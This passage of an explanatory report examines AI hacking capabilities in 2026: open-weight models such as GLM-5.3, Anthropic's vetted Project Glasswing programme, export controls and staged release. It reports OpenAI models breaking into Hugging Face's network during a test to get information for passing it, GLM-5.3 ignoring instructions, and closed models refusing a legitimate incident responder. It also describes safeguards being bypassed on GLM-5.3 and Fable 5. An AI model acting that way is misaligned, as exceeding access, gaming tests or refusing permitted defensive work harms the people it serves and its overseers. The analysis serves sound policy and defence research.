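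AISI concluded that the best open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. It had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it tested the models on only a few networks. AISI probably also underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not try to maximize their performance.

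The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because no staff defend them and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. This limits what the results can show about real attacks, but it matters less for the gap between open and closed models, since both were given the same test.

Models released only months apart can differ greatly in ability. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but it scored 21.4% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. The gap is also measured from the date a closed model was released or announced. Its developer may have had the model for months by then, so the gap between open models and the best ones in existence is probably longer.

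UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most serious result on ExploitBench is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

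*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites this result as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". That was a reasonable reading of Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3, the subject of the same article, had just scored far higher on the same test.

### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights, saying it needed about two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The weights came out on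 25 August, three days ahead of Z.ai's deadline, according to noze's account of the release, *GLM-5.3*.

Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. That was a good reason to pause and test, but eleven days is very little time to act on the results. Better screening would protect only Z.ai's own service. The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it cannot enforce that rule on anyone who has the weights. It acknowledged before the release that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. The delay probably did more good by giving Z.ai's partners early access and setting an example for other Chinese developers.

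In September, Anthropic compared the published model with Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted in April because of its hacking ability (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog. Anyone could therefore download nearly the same ability four to five months after Anthropic had judged it too dangerous for general release. Z.ai's ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two used somewhat different methods.

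Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that Z.ai's "lax safeguards" had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but noted that defenders could also benefit from the model.

The comparison is fair for people who use each company's own service. It matters much less for someone who downloads GLM-5.3, because that person could remove stronger refusals as well. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, many of Claude's protections would also stop working. Most of the extra danger comes from publishing such a capable model, and Z.ai could have avoided it only by keeping the weights private.

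Anthropic sells a competing product, so tests by others are important. CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October the security company Irregular tested whether it could carry out 13 complex, multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

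These tests measure what models can do rather than the harm they have caused. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who builds open models, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and a month is a short time to plan a major attack. Criminals were already using other open-weight models by then, as in the August attacks on printer software.

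### Attempts to make open weights safer

Since users can reverse a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous information. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with about 7 billion weights. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but were otherwise about as capable as unfiltered ones. They also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with earlier kinds of protection. But a filtered model could still use the missing information if a user supplied it.

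Filtering therefore seems most useful against an attacker who lacks the specialised knowledge to know what to look for. It is harder to apply to hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous biological viruses and still have a good general model, but a model needs to be able to find and understand flaws in code to program well. Even a model trained without any examples of attacks might be able to work out how to write one.

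Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers assumed that somebody would misuse the larger model, and trained a copy of it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not placed in its "high" risk category. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available, but it was not a large advance over them.

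This is a much better test than asking whether the unmodified model refuses bad requests, because it allows for what a skilled attacker might do after the release. However, its result depends on the methods of 2025, and Z.ai has since shown how much a model's hacking ability can improve with further training. OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by comparing its model with other open models, and this reasoning could justify a long series of releases that each increase the risk slightly.

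Other researchers are trying to build models that resist tampering. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a recent study that found no existing method withstands every attack. These methods can still make misuse slower and more expensive, but none makes it safe to publish the weights of a model that would be very dangerous without safeguards.

### The dispute over limits in 2026

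The United States has no general ban on publishing weights, but Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Scores of businesses have also endorsed open weights, which they say give more people access to advanced AI and keep the market competitive.

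Chinese open-weight models give Huang's side a strong practical argument. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the danger that Chinese AI poses to American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable models with open weights. If American companies stopped publishing weights, foreign criminals would still have GLM-5.3, while American businesses and researchers who need an open model would depend more on Chinese ones. Publishing an American model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would add little to the risk of criminal hacking. This argument does not justify publishing a model that is far more dangerous than any open one.

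Amodei, of Anthropic, favours more caution. The case for his position is that a company cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, but can still publish a model it has kept closed for too long. Even a short delay could help if defenders use it well. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with hacking skills close to the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

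Other critics think that Amodei has not accounted for how far open models have spread. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that nearly all the defences he has proposed assume that bad actors do not have the weights. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and their three closest intelligence partners already believe that nobody can restrict powerful hacking abilities to good actors any longer. If that is right, governments should devote more of their effort to repairing vulnerable systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that trying to keep advanced models away from bad actors could divert money and attention from such repairs.

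Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power. An open model continues to work even if its developer raises prices, changes its politics or gives in to a government. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, makes a similar case for activists under authoritarian rule. Amodei considers irreversibility the main danger of open weights, but it is also what makes them valuable here. Still, open weights spread power only to a limited extent because developers can stop sharing whenever they like, as Bostrom noted.

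Lambert has argued for calm on technical grounds. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, he argued that open models keep up with closed ones better on well-known tests than in varied practical work. He has also pointed out that the cost of computing limits how many people can run the largest models at scale. Ament and colleagues' experiments partly support him, since they spent more than $100,000 before their attacks on Firefox worked reliably. But AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost only $46 with GLM-5.2. At that rate, an attacker could try 1,000 similar networks for about $46,000, which would deter most amateurs but not a successful criminal gang.

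The Chinese government officially supports open development. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for cross-border open-source communities and presented shared technology as a way to help poorer countries benefit from AI. Z.ai applied the same idea to security, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too, and said that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but it does not by itself show that everyone else should get the weights.

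Nearly everyone in the dispute over open-weight models has something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and open ones are often cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for the open GLM-5.2. According to Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Lambert notes that some investors may support openness to protect companies they own. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, as its open models attracted attention abroad. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow.

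Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more widely available as evidence of its safety builds up. Z.ai's delay was a very short version of this. Under a stricter version, a developer could publish a model's weights freely if testers could not modify it to be more dangerous than existing open models. Otherwise, the developer would have to keep it closed until defences had improved. Regulators would need to compare each release with the open models available on a fixed date as well as with the latest one, or the permitted level of danger would rise with every release. They would also need China's cooperation, because a developer anywhere can publish weights for the whole world.

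## Giving defenders access first

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish can still give vetted users access to it, so that they can fix their weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool.

Drexler's plan for the first assemblers relied on a head start too, but nobody has been able to try it. AI companies began trying selective access on a large scale in 2026. It needs three things:

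1. The gatekeeper can tell defenders from attackers.
2. The people it excludes stay excluded. They cannot steal the model, use a vetted organisation's account or get an equally good model elsewhere.
3. The head start is longer than the time defenders need to make repairs.

Keeping attackers out gets harder as more defenders are given access. Suppose each vetted organisation has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account during the head start. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The 0.1% is invented, but 5,000 is a low estimate of the number of defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. A stolen account does less harm than stolen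 weights, though, because the company can close the account.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Anthropic still needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous uses. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to use the time before then.

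Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the added organisations.

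Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check most of it yet.

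Repairs are easier to track for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, some without an outside review, and the maintainers had patched 629.

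VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security company's analysis, called the results "a staggering failure". It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented 217 as the total number of fixes from the whole project. That is too low, since Mozilla alone made more. But even Anthropic's figure of 629 is only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers.

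VulnCheck also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had risen from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase does not show whether outsiders are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck took it as a sign that they were doing so while Anthropic's reports waited. If they were, attackers could be among them, and the head start would be shorter than it looked.

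Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders repaired flaws before attackers learned of them, so it does not help much in judging the programme.

### How much better the model was

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound formidable. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, two skills that people often confuse.

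Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AISI also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's main advantages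 for defenders were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save time.

Project Glasswing kept a powerful tool for building attacks away from attackers and helped defenders search for flaws. Epoch's review supports the first benefit much more strongly. Defenders outside the programme could have done a lot of the searching with public models if somebody had paid for it.

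### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most hacking work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

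The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But this is Anthropic's own account of evidence against its product.

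The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described this as part of a "fragile truce". Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts innocent programming work more often.

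Nationality is a poor way to tell attackers from defenders, because many people who protect American companies are foreign and some criminals are American. Anthropic could not apply the nationality rule, so it took Mythos 5 away from the partners it had vetted, although they could still use Mythos Preview.

In mid-June, while both new models were offline, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Anyone of any nationality could download it, and the Commerce Department's order did not apply to it. GLM-5.2 was far worse than Mythos Preview at building attacks, so its release did not remove the reason to restrict Mythos 5. But the order also took Fable 5 away from the public because of a task that much weaker models could do, and that restriction probably achieved very little.

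The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network over a weekend and reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had done it during a test. Sherman (2026) explains in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the models were trying to get information that would help them pass the test.

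Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried leading closed models. Asking a model what an attack command did meant submitting the real command, and the companies' safeguards blocked these requests. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked out in hours what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. Such an analysis usually takes days. Running the model privately also kept the credentials in the records within the company.

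People quickly began citing the incident in the dispute over open models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Sherman pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help.

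Delangue's business depends on open models, but his company's report was more careful. It said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

One incident is enough to show that a gatekeeper can shut out a real defender in an emergency. A better filter might not solve the problem, because a list of attack commands looks much the same whoever submits it. The gatekeeper therefore has to know who is asking.

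The incident does not show how often this happens, and it is not clear that the refusals let the intruder do more damage. It also does not show that vetting fails, because Hugging Face was apparently not in OpenAI's vetted programme at the time. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI added the company afterwards.

Hugging Face's experience is also weak evidence for publishing the most powerful models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but was still good enough to read the records of the attack, which is easier than building an attack. This supports having open models of about that ability, but a stronger model would also help attackers more.

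Vetting customers would not have prevented the intrusion, because it came from a closed model that its own developer was testing. Selective access protects against misuse by outsiders, but the developer still has to keep control of the model.

### How vetted access has changed since

In August Anthropic began giving more defenders the results of Mythos 5's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask it for anything else. Drexler's sealed laboratories similarly let out information but not dangerous objects. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code, so Anthropic's approach depends on customers scanning only code they own.

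In October Anthropic divided its vetted access into three levels:

- Defense Access covers incident response and the analysis of malicious software, which is the kind of work Hugging Face needed to do.
- Red Team Access adds practice attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them.
- Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organisations, including the existing Glasswing partners.

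Anthropic tested these access levels on 50 simulated hacking tasks with its Claude Opus 5.5 model. The Hacker News reports that the safeguards blocked every task for an ordinary user and 46 for a user with Defense Access. They blocked none for a user with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. At that level, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic has approved the right people.

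These tasks were attacks, so the test does not show how often the safeguards would still stop an honest investigator. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is too slow for an organisation that has just discovered an intrusion, so organisations have to apply before they need help. Anthropic also keeps most users' data to watch for misuse, whereas Hugging Face was glad to keep its records private. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

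Hugging Face would probably be more likely to get help from a closed model now, if it had enrolled in advance. A small company that has never thought about such programmes would be no better off than Hugging Face was in July.

### The head start and the time to repair

In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The first open-weight model to come close, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, arrived sooner, on 25 August, 140 days after the announcement of Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's comparison, it built working attacks nearly as often as Mythos Preview.

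For a single flaw, 140 days looks long enough. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, users then have about 45 days to install the patch before the details become public. That makes

14 + 45 = 59 days

so maintainers who received a report by 27 June could have finished in time. Some equipment takes much longer. Industrial control systems received minor updates only every 178 days on average in RAND's study, so a repair might not reach one for 14 + 178 = 192 days.

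The two-week average probably covers only patched flaws, and most reports were still pending. Openwall (2026), a security website, recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May. Comparing them with the 2 November figures roughly shows how fast the queue moves. The middle row assumes that both totals grew at a steady rate between the two dates.

| Date | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Patched | Share patched |
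|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 25 August (estimate) | about 3,600 | about 400 | 11% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

In the 164 days between the first and last rows, maintainers patched 532 flaws, about 3.2 a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At 3.2 a day, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. To finish within another 140 days, they would have to work about ten times as fast.

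The real situation is somewhat better than this, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, some reports are false alarms, and many flaws are minor. In November, Anthropic also changed how it counts duplicates, which makes the two dates harder to compare. But these corrections would have to be very large to close a tenfold gap.

The head start was therefore long enough for an organisation like Mozilla, which has paid staff and can send out its own updates, but far too short for open-source projects that depend on volunteers. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

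In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, provided as credits for using Claude. The credits can pay for AI to draft and test patches, but not directly for the time volunteers spend reviewing them.

### Who gets in

The Stimson Center objects that selective access favours large firms and rich countries. Project Glasswing's original membership supports this criticism, since all eleven outside launch partners were American and most were very large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, described the programme as limited to "a few major technology companies". That description omits about 40 other organisations that had access from the start, but a small business or a government in a poor country had little hope of joining.

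Anthropic's best reply is that it chose organisations whose software many others use. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital in a poor country benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if the hospital has never heard of Mythos. But this does not help with software written specifically for a hospital or ministry, or with old machines that no longer receive updates.

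The October rules let individuals apply, but only for Defense Access. They also let Anthropic consider an applicant's country, including the risk that the government there could force the applicant to hand over access. The US government helps review new applicants for Specialized Access. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they mean an American company and the American government decide which foreign defenders get the best tools. Those defenders have good reason to want an open model as well, even a weaker one.

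A gatekeeper could reduce this unfairness without admitting everyone. It could publish its criteria, let rejected applicants appeal to somebody outside the company, and offer to scan the systems of hospitals and public agencies that it would not trust with the model itself, giving them only the results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. A body that included several countries would be harder to accuse of favouritism, although it might take longer to agree on whom to admit.

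### Whether a few months are worth having

Uren objects that open-weight models have made the debate over Mythos moot. That became largely true for Mythos Preview itself on 25 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

The objection is much weaker for the 140 days before that. In that time Mozilla repaired its 271 flaws, and by May the security company Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August found fewer flaws to exploit in that software than he would have in April. Most open-source projects made much less progress in those months, but giving attackers Mythos Preview on the first day would not have made them any safer.

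The same reasoning applies to each new model. Mythos 5 was well ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so restricting it still kept some capability from attackers after August. If open models continue to trail by roughly four to seven months, a developer can expect each restriction to help for about that long. Defenders benefit most from that time if repairs begin at once, so a developer that plans to restrict its next model should find people to review and install the patches before it starts looking for flaws.
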